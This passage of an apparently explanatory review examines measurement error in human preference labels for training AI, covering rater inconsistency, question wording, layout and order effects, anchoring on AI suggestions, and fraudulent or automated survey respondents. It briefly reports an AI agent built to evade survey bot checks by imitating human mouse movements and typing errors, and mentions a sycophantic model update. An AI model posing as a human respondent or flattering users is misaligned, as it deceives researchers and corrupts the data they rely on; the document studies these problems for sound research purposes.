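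The headline figure does not reflect that distinction. In one of the unequal pairs, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it records. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find the second more harmful, and about half of them scored it more than 15 points higher for harm. The headline figure counts these raters as inconsistent. Across the four unequal pairs, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were in the direction the researchers expected.

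The 78 results (11.6%) that they call strongly inconsistent are better evidence. In 47 of these, a rater's scores for two equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder prompt at least 15 points above the worse one. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Even the prompts paired as equivalent may not be equivalent. Raters scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other on average, and if both came from the same original request, the language model had been instructed to make them differ in harm. In a more convincing pair, both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app, in different words. Their average scores were nearly the same, at 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

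Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict on a prompt. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

Inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as among prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues treat low ratios as a sign of real, structured views. The half of the raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. To see how inconsistent raters affect verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. They report that filtering out the highly inconsistent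 raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives a smaller effect than the published 18.6%. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, or 7.3%. The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, although no developer would apply both filters. Removing half of the raters at random would presumably flip some close verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

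The ratio also has a more basic flaw. It measures how widely a rater's scores spread across different prompts, but Li and colleagues designed their prompts to vary in harm, so a careful rater's scores should spread out. Because the scale stops at 0 and 100, strict raters can then look more consistent than lenient ones.

Suppose an average person would give the five prompts in a theme scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder prompts outside it scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict rater adds 40 points to every score and a lenient rater subtracts 40, with scores capped at the ends of the scale. Each rater would give the same scores on any other day.

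| | Scores within the theme | Scores outside it | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.06 |
| Lenient rater | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.74 |

The strict rater seems far more consistent only because the scale stops at 100. On a theme milder than the other prompts, the lenient rater would seem more consistent. But the themes include child harm and self-harm, and prompts on such subjects are probably worse than average, so the scale could produce at least some of the link between consistency and strictness. Researchers could measure how much by giving the same people the same prompts again.

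A further result in the appendix counts against any filtering by rater. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in the ratio as differences between raters, and raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

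### Would a better noise model be enough?

Many machine learning researchers would answer that they already know how to handle unreliable raters. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, can include a reliability k_i for each rater i:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k_i × (r_A − r_B))

For someone who guesses, k_i is close to 0, and the guesses hardly affect the scores. More elaborate versions add terms for difficult items.

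Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions exist but give two reasons why they still need their categories. First, each kind of answer needs its own treatment, and a single noise term does not distinguish an answer that reveals nothing about a person's values from one that reveals them only under a particular wording. Second, they found that inconsistency leaned towards leniency, whereas ordinary noise models assume that errors fall evenly on both sides.

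Their point about treatment is the stronger of the two, since the lean towards leniency may partly reflect the scale. A reliability term would deal with the driver's clicks on medical questions if he guessed at everything, but he may have firm opinions about recipes. It would not correct the translator's answers, because their consistency would give her a high k_i. If each rater sees each pair once, reliability is usually estimated by comparing raters with one another, which can make an honest minority look unreliable.

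Repeated questions avoid this problem because they compare raters with themselves. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to identify a rater who guesses throughout, but not to rank ordinary raters.

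### Splitting a label into its parts

Survey researchers describe how far repeated measurements agree as reliability. In classical test theory it has an exact definition:

Reliability = variance of the true values / variance of the recorded values

A reliability of 1 means that all the differences in the data are real, and a reliability of 0 means that they are all error. Labels complicate this definition, because people can disagree about which differences are real. Chew and colleagues split the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t into five parts:

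Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The function f turns these parts into a probability for each possible label. For the cautious and blunt replies, they would mean the following:

- μ_j is the view of the pair that raters share.
- δ_ij is rater i's own stable interpretation of the pair, where it departs from the shared view.
- β_j is the difficulty of the pair, which would be high if both replies were full of medical terms.
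- ρ_i is a tendency that rater i brings to every pair, such as a habit of missing sarcasm or favouring caution.
- σ_ijt is passing noise from tiredness, distraction or a slip of the finger.

δ_ij is error if the developer wants one correct answer, but part of the truth if they want to know what people think. The same labels can therefore have low reliability for the first purpose and high reliability for the second. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The nurse's conviction and the translator's reading of "better" would both count as δ_ij, so even a perfect estimate of every part would not distinguish them.

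Chew and colleagues applied the model to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labeled 500 items and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four raters judged whether each answer and explanation made sense, without being shown who had written it. Chew and colleagues used these judgments to measure error in two ways, and also modeled how often the raters accepted one another's answers.

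| What the model predicts | Variance between items | Variance between people | Other variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label departs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between two ways of scoring the label |
| A rater later rejects their own answer | 0.00 | 1.41 | Not estimated |
| A judge accepts an answer | 0.94 | 1.16 between judges, 0.02 between writers | 0.23 between pairings of writer and judge |

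Errors measured against the consensus depended mostly on the item. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, while text features such as sentence length and shared words explained very little. Errors measured against each rater's own later view depended almost entirely on the person, and ambiguity lowered the odds of these errors by about a third. People tended to stand by their answers on the items that divided the group. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came largely from stable differences in interpretation, so training on the full distribution of labels may suit this task better than training on a consensus.

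The design can't fully support that conclusion. Under Chew and colleagues' formula for a task with individual truths, the variances between writers and between pairings should be much larger than the variance between items, but they were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, which may only mean that some people accept explanations more readily than others. Chew and colleagues also point out that pairings can agree for mundane reasons, such as a shared shortcut or the same training.

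The study did not measure passing noise either, since nobody labeled an item twice. The model's two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, one that takes the explanation into account and one that ignores it. Judging that an old answer makes sense is also easier than giving the same answer again from scratch. The finding about ambiguity is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous when the raters accepted more than one label for it. The results also come from only four people and one task. Chew and colleagues recommend that future projects have raters repeat some judgments and give several raters the same items, which would make the parts easier to separate.

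### Random errors and the training signal

Random errors don't cancel out when raters choose between two replies. If 80% of raters prefer the cautious reply, four times as many people can choose the blunt reply by mistake as can make the opposite mistake. This differs from an average of, say, reported hours of television, where overestimates offset underestimates.

Let p be the true share that prefers the cautious reply, and suppose each choice has a probability e of coming out reversed. The recorded share is then

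Recorded share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random flips pull the share of raters choosing each response towards 50%. When 20% of choices flip, the share's distance from 50% shrinks by two-fifths. The reward gap between the two responses shrinks by at least as much, because the reward model learns that gap as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share choosing the first response.

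| True share | Recorded share | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |

A flip rate of 20% is plausible. If the flip rate is e, two choices by the same person agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², because either both are right or both are reversed. At e = 0.2 this is 68%, the same as the agreement in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest. The true rate could be lower, because some people who did not repeat their choice may have switched to "about the same" instead of the other reply.

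But guessing can produce the same agreement. If raters had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, and an 80% preference among the firm choices would appear as only 61% in the data. Researchers can't distinguish the two situations by repeating each pair once. They could with several repeats, because a rater would always give the same answer on pairs where they had a firm preference and would split evenly on the others.

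Flips also make data collection more expensive. The number of judgments needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its distance from 50%. If 20% of choices flip, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many judgments.

The smaller gaps matter most when a reward model must trade one quality against another. Suppose 80% of people prefer accurate replies to inaccurate ones, but accuracy is hard to judge, so 20% of those choices flip. Suppose 70% prefer friendly replies to curt ones, and nobody misjudges friendliness. The true reward gaps are 1.39 for accuracy and 0.85 for friendliness, but the model learns 0.75 and 0.85. If its scores add up the two qualities, it will rank a friendly, inaccurate reply above a curt, accurate one. More labels with the same flip rate would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

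In the running example, coverage and nonresponse error had already reduced the estimate from the true 50% to 35%. If 20% of choices flip, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.35, or 41%. After training with a τ of 0.1, the assistant would give the cautious reply about 3% of the time, up from one time in 430. The estimate is nearer the truth only by accident, because users are evenly divided and flips pull every estimate towards an even split. If the true share had been 20%, the same flips would have made the estimate worse. A developer who measured the flip rate with a retest could reverse the formula and recover the 35%. That would correct the measurement error but move the estimate six points further from what users want, because the errors from coverage and nonresponse would remain.

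## How question design changes the answers

Random mistakes by raters move the recorded share of preferences for a response towards 50%. A flaw in the instructions, question wording, response options or screen layout can move that share in either direction, because every rater encounters the same flaw. A retest may not reveal it.

### One comparison in four steps

Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks whether it is serious. A rater compares two replies, a cautious one of 200 words and a blunt one of 40. The rater sees the question "Which response is better?" and a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Survey researchers divide answering into understanding the question, recalling relevant information, making a judgment and choosing an option, and a rater can go wrong at each step.

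To understand the question, a rater must decide what "better" means, and for whom. The developer's instructions may settle this, but survey respondents tend not to read instructions, especially if they think they already understand the question. A rater on her fortieth question about headaches has little reason to reopen long instructions.

In a survey, retrieval means searching memory, for instance for the date of one's last visit to a doctor. When a rater compares two replies, most of the relevant material is on the screen, so retrieval is mostly reading. A rater who skims may remember only the end of the second reply. If the replies are about a headache, she may also remember an uncle whose headache turned out to be a tumor, though on another day she might not.

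At the judgment step, the annotator has to weigh accuracy, tone, completeness and the cost of a needless appointment, but the question doesn't tell her how much each should count. She may be tempted to judge something easy to see, such as length, and let that decide the rest.

Finally, the rater has to turn a mild preference into a point on the scale. Where one rater chooses "slightly better", another with the same preference chooses "better", and a rater may also pick the answer she thinks the client wants. The options can also change what she thinks the question is asking. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered six degrees of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". A rater who had been comparing tone might notice that option and start checking facts.

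HelpSteer2 left out a tie option to discourage neutral answers and make raters look harder at small differences. On 22% of the pairs, the raters' choices averaged about zero. Some of those raters probably saw a small difference and disagreed about it, and others were probably guessing.

### Shortcuts and screen layout

Satisficing, or giving an acceptable answer with little effort, takes several forms. Some respondents choose the first reasonable option. Some say yes to every yes/no question (acquiescence) or pick the same position on every scale (straightlining). Others learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no", which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. Eye-tracking studies have found that people don't read every option in a select-all-that-apply list.

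In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether layout affects labels too. They randomly assigned 917 American Prolific members to one of five screen designs. Each rater judged up to 50 tweets, from a set of 3,000, for offensive language and hate speech. In every design, three people judged each tweet.

| Design | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
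| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters applied each label least often when both were on a single screen, which fits the idea that people tick one box and move on. When raters went through the whole batch twice, once for each label, they applied the second label less often than raters who had started with it. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason.

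If the correlation between two labels from the same rater (ρ) is 0.1, the difference between two designs has a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points. The seven-point gap in offensive language is then far too large to be chance. The paper also reports a statistically significant 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two designs with two screens per tweet, but with this standard error that gap could easily be chance.

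The differences between the labels also affected the models trained on them. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each design and measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets labeled as offensive (or hateful) and its accuracy on the rest. For offensive language, models trained on the single-screen labels scored 77%, against 79–80% for the others. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68% to 70%. The single-screen models did worst on offensive language whichever design had supplied the test labels. But models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others, so there is little sign that they learned patterns specific to that design.

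Eckman and colleagues call this experiment a clear example of a survey finding that also holds for labeling. Layout does matter in both, but the direction of its effect is less settled. In a 2022 trial that Kern and colleagues describe, raters who saw both questions on one screen labeled 40.0% of tweets as offensive. Splitting the questions reduced the figure to 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, but in 2023 splitting them increased it. A developer therefore can't assume that a layout recommended in a survey textbook will change labels the same way it changes survey answers.

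Preference projects also often ask several questions about one pair. The HelpSteer2 raters gave ten scores before they stated a preference, rating both replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The experiment would be easy to repeat there by asking half of the raters for the preference alone.

### What the rater saw just before

An order effect occurs when an answer depends on where the question or item comes in a sequence. An earlier item can make the next one seem more different from it, which is called contrast. For example, a rude tweet may seem harmless after a vicious one. An earlier item can also make the next one seem more similar, which is called assimilation, as when one dishonest politician makes the others seem less honest. Opinions are especially prone to order effects because people often form them while answering.

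Both effects occur in labels. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that a label could make the same label more or less likely on the next item, and that a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. A rater who worked on the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect. After a run of highly subjective texts, the rater became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the following texts lower subjectivity scores.

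Order effects can also build up over a session. In a 2024 experiment by Beck and colleagues, raters were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later. The design couldn't show whether they were tired, had become used to bad language or had changed their standards. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions could shift preference labels in a consistent direction. They propose an audit but have not measured the effect.

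Context should affect comparisons less than it affects scores. If an excellent pair of replies makes both replies in the next pair look poor, the effect largely cancels when the rater compares them. The effect doesn't cancel if the context changes what the rater values. After ten long replies, a short one may come as a relief, and after several alarming replies, an ordinary recommendation to see a doctor may seem measured.

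The standard remedy for order effects is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. This doesn't remove the effects, but it stops one sequence from influencing everyone in the same way. The effects then show up as disagreement between raters, and the Estonian team thinks they caused some of the disagreement in its data. Shuffling conflicts with active learning, in which the model selects what people label next, although a team could still shuffle within each batch. Software should also save the order each rater saw.

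### Suggested answers

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion. When the suggestion comes from software, researchers also call this automation bias. Similarly, survey respondents who see the answer they gave last time tend to say that it still applies. In labeling, suggestions are usually meant to save money, since checking an AI's label should take less time than producing one.

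The effect on subjective labels can be very large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations, including 200 from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each quote and could apply any of 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's tags, either listed under the quote, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer screen.

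When raters worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested tags, 40% of those tags were applied by a majority of raters. When raters saw the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on the presentation. The share of suggested tags that all five raters applied rose from 8% to 38% when the tags were already highlighted. When raters saw the suggestions in a text list, the number of quotes tagged "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, which would change a reader's idea of why people got vaccinated. The suggestions made raters more confident but didn't save time.

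Some of the extra tags may have been correct. Unaided raters had 20 tags to consider and probably missed some that applied, which a suggestion would have reminded them of. The experiment had no independent set of correct answers, so it can't separate helpful reminders from undue influence. It does show that agreement can be a misleading measure of quality. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unwarranted tags. The score was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

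Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task with right answers. Their 2,784 American raters each saw ten tables from company reports, with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers supplied the "AI" values themselves so that they could control the errors. Because every rater saw suggestions, the experiment can show what makes people rely on them more or less, but not how much answers change when raters see suggestions rather than none.

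In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the raters had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These raters rejected fewer suggestions than the others and let more errors through, as survey research on motivated misreporting predicts. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for the raters' characteristics. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group flag errors and another correct them, but they did not test this.

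Raters who saw three wrong suggestions at the start judged the remaining tables about as well as those who saw three correct ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of raters also made no clear difference. Raters who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through, but the kind of error mattered much more. Raters caught 82% of values with wrong digits but only 31% of values that didn't fit the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

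For preference data, the equivalent design would show the rater which reply an AI judge preferred and ask whether she agreed. The vaccine quotes are the closer model for this task, because raters comparing a cautious reply with a blunt one have no table to check against. A developer who wants to use human preferences to check AI judges would be wise to hide the AI's choice until the rater has answered.

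### Left against right

Most of the evidence so far concerns hate speech, tags and emissions tables. A preference task shows two replies side by side, so the order of the replies becomes another part of the question's design.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The team suggests that raters may favour whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. When raters scored replies individually, the second reply scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This is consistent with the second replies being better, but raters may have read the replies in the same order when scoring them, so recency could have affected the scores too.

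Studies that control for position find little or no position bias among people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used comparisons with replies in randomized positions, and humans chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. One AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. An even average could still hide some raters who always choose the first reply and others who always choose the second. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, provides some evidence against this. It repeated 10% of its comparisons with the replies swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time.

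Randomizing the order of the replies takes little effort and limits the error from any remaining position bias. In the running example, coverage, nonresponse and random slips had left the share choosing the cautious reply at 41%. Suppose raters make a tenth of their choices by taking the first reply. If the cautious reply always comes first, the recorded share is 0.9 × 41% + 10%, or 47%. If it comes first half the time, the share is 0.9 × 41% + 5%, or 42%. The careless choices then pull the estimate slightly towards 50%, as random flips do, instead of consistently favouring the cautious reply.

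### Scores against choices

A developer can ask raters to score each reply separately or to choose between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares both methods on the same replies. Replies were scored from 1 to 7, and raters choosing between two could declare a tie. The scores were then converted into choices, with the higher-scoring reply as the winner. Across 500 pairs, the two methods gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. Chance would have given about 33%, based on how often each method produced a tie or a win for either side.

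Scores and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%.

In the paper, raters using the choice format agreed with one another 62.7% of the time, counting a match as full agreement and a tie on only one side as half. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices (40.6% plus half of 45%). Disagreement between the formats was therefore about as common as disagreement between people using the choice format. The two calculations may have combined raters differently. The experiment also can't show that the format caused the disagreement, because that would require the same people to use both formats, with a retest in each to measure their ordinary inconsistency.

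When the same people scored replies and stated a preference between them in one task, for HelpSteer2, the correlation between the difference in helpfulness scores and the stated preference was 0.90. This probably overstates how interchangeable the formats are, because raters may have wanted to be consistent with the scores they had just given. Scores also miss small differences. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one reply.

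Bansal and colleagues also think that people look for different things when they score a reply on its own than when they compare two. In one pair, raters called the first reply dull and preferred the second for its density, but the second got a low score on its own, partly for being too dense. The paper's abstract describes the reverse, saying that raters give dense replies higher scores but favour accuracy when they compare. There may be no general pattern, and a handful of explanations from raters is too few to tell.

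### Instructions that move preferences

The most direct evidence that wording changes choices comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a driving game. The vehicle loses a point with every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One path may have earned more points so far while the other shows better decisions. If people choose the path with better decisions, an algorithm designed to treat their choices as comparisons of points will learn the wrong thing.

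The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a particular standard. One group saw the relevant quantities already calculated, and another was trained in the standard. Both groups made choices close to it. Changing only the question, for a third group, also moved choices in the intended direction, though the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. Training in one of the standards didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because of fatigue.

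Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this effect as a tool, since the data fit the algorithm better and the value of coins and goals never changed. But it also means that such data can't be read as a plain record of what people want. The effect may be smaller in text, where raters usually compare single replies and the standards they studied tend to coincide. Still, "which reply is more helpful?" and "which reply would you rather receive?" differ at least as much as the questions about driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers once they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A rater who likes blunt advice might therefore choose cautious replies for other people's sake.

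*Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an elicitation step meant to bring raters' lived experience into their judgments. The 60 people who went through it gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among the 44 who did not. The p-value is 0.029 when each rater is counted once. It falls below 0.0001 when all 1,040 ratings are treated as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence because ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The increase was 0.28 among raters with relevant experience and 0.40 among those without it. If the step mainly drew out experience, the first group should have shown the larger increase. The step may instead have made harm more salient to everyone.

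Examples in the instructions can also change the answers. Survey questions that list only common examples lead people to leave out uncommon ones, and Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that raters also rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines. Suppose the developer's instructions contain one worked example, in which the winning reply tells the user to see a doctor. If a quarter of the raters who would have chosen the blunt reply follow the example, the recorded share choosing the cautious reply rises from 41% to 56%, when the true share is 50%. After training with a τ of 0.1, the assistant would give the cautious reply about 91% of the time, compared with 3% without the example.

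### Finding a bad question before it is used

Survey organizations look for such problems in advance. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks a few people to answer a draft question and explain how they understood it. A small pilot then shows how long people take and how often they give up or choose "don't know". Drafting and testing can take months. Eckman and colleagues recommend the same for labeling, though the case for it rests on experience with surveys. Their 2026 course slides list pretesting among the things machine learning pipelines lack. The recommendation still seems safe, because ten interviews would cost very little next to a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

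Survey researchers also advise using plain words and putting definitions on the screen, because respondents seldom click on links or hover over a term to see what it means. OpenAI's rating screen for InstructGPT put extra information for three of its questions behind links. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether plainer wording or visible definitions improve labels. In the emissions experiment, raters missed many errors of definition even with the rules in front of them, which suggests that visibility alone is not enough. Those rules were technical, however, and "better for the person who asked" would be much easier to apply.

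Interviews can show that people read a question differently, but only an experiment can measure how much this affects their answers. A developer can randomly give half of the raters one version of the question and half another, as Kern and colleagues did with layouts. Detecting a gap of five percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,600 independent judgments of each version. This method works as well for labels as for surveys, and it doesn't require anyone to know the true answer. However, it shows only that the versions produce different answers, and someone still has to decide which version is the right one to use.

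### The pull of length, confidence and flattery

Raters who take shortcuts might reward replies for looking thorough. Bansal and colleagues checked for this and found no noticeable difference in average length between preferred and rejected replies. All the replies came from a small model with a low length limit, so their lengths could not differ much.

Reward models can also learn to favour long replies when raters don't. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected replies in some pairs. The correlation between a reply's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which leaves no information about preferences. A confusing question that leads people to guess could therefore produce a reward model that favours long replies, even if nobody prefers them.

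The effects of confidence and flattery are harder to assess, because confident replies are often better and users may have good reasons to thank an agreeable assistant. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update does not separate flattery from the other changes. A cleaner test would show some raters advice with a compliment and others the same advice without it, and would compare hesitant and confident versions of the same answer in the same way. The developer could then measure how many percentage points the compliment or tone alone changed the ratings by.

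### Checks during collection

Many projects ask raters to explain their choices, partly to make them think. Wu's main experiment casts doubt on using explanations as a check. Fifty Prolific members compared pairs of replies and then justified each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then, after a swap, praised the accuracy of the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet.

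Wu concludes that people construct preferences as they answer. The swaps are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because participants could no longer see both replies and had good reason to trust the page. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, which is different from having had no preference, and some justifications still matched the original choice. The result does show that a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the rater meant to make the recorded choice. Keeping both replies visible while raters explain their choices would be a sensible precaution.

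Testing the reward model may not reveal errors caused by question wording and layout. When Wu swapped 10% of the training labels, the model's accuracy on pairs fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. Swapping labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than swapping the same number on clear pairs, and wording and layout are most likely to change people's choices when the replies are close.

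One of the few checks that researchers have tried directly on labels is to show a rater the same item twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) did this in four language tasks and found that raters often contradicted themselves. Exact repeats measure noise, so a team that suspects the question design is affecting answers needs to change something between the two showings, as *PARIKSHA* did with the positions of the responses.

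Paradata are records of how someone answered, such as the time spent on each screen, the device used or mouse movements. In surveys, they help identify people who rush, and a message asking them to slow down has worked without making them quit. For labels, the evidence is mixed. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower raters did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

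In preference data, people also answer quickly when the choice is easy. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. It compares times only within similar groups, such as one rater's answers, because some people read faster than others. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training to perform equally well. The response times were simulated too, so the test assumed that faster answers reflect stronger preferences. A rater who chooses the blunt reply after four seconds may feel strongly about it or may not have read the other one. To judge which is true, it is better to compare the four seconds with the time it would take to read 240 words than with the average time for the task.

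## Careless raters, false identities and answers written by AI

A choice of the blunt reply made in four seconds may come from a person who read neither reply. It may also come from a worker in Nairobi using a Spaniard's account, a rater who pasted both replies into a chatbot, or a program running unattended. The developer receives the same record in every case, but these cases produce different errors and call for different remedies.

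### People, borrowed accounts and programs

An inattentive rater belongs to the target population but doesn't record a real judgment, so her answer contains measurement error. Deleting it leaves her real preference out of the data. If careless raters tend to be younger or busier than careful ones, deleting their answers replaces measurement error with nonresponse error.

An automated agent is a program that completes the task by itself. Survey researchers would call it an ineligible unit, meaning something in the sample that doesn't belong to the target population, so it adds coverage error. A developer can delete its answers without losing anyone's views.

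A rater who consults an AI is eligible, but if she submits the AI's choice as her own, that is again measurement error. Some consultations do no harm, and asking a chatbot to explain a medical term may help her judge the replies better.

A person with a false profile may work carefully and still fall outside the target population. The false profile also distorts any weighting that relies on it. Suppose 20% of users are over 65 but only 2% of raters claim to be, so the developer counts each of those raters' labels ten times. If half of them are really 25, then 1% of all raters supply 10% of the weighted estimate while representing an age group they know little about.

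AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work. Pay depends on the country, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through a European or American account. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the right country, and splits the pay with the account's owner. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification, but the sellers offer accounts that have already passed it. Nobody knows how many accounts are traded. The reporters paid one seller $100 and received nothing, so some of the offers are scams.

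False locations also explain some responses that researchers had blamed on bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey platform CloudResearch, on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor answers. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian English name ("brinjal"). Litman's team then invited suspected bots to video interviews and met people, many of whom spoke little English. They also said "yes" more often than "no", perhaps to qualify for more studies, so their careless answers don't average out.

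### How many respondents are programs

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of automated agents. The team recruited 5,200 respondents under 13 conditions on 10 platforms and used software that checks for signs of automation in the environment where the survey runs. The software flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor, like those of the simple scripted bots that have long been a problem in online surveys. The team also had three AI chatbots take the survey, and the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures.

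Differences between human respondents affected data quality more than AI agents or people using AI did. Platforms that recruit their own members supplied better data than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels, and this gap was several times larger than the effect of either.

Prolific has a stake in these results because it sells access to its own members. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection software. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, promises customers twice the cost of any response found to involve an AI agent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an agent that evades standard checks, declined to join the study. He objects that outsiders can't test the software.

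In a pilot, the software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.4%, so the 1% flagged on most platforms might all be false alarms. The pilot also can't show how many agents the software misses when their makers try to hide them, as with Westwood's agent, which imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors.

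*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, depending on which of seven platforms supplied them. The rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and about 40% on MTurk. Among people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed.

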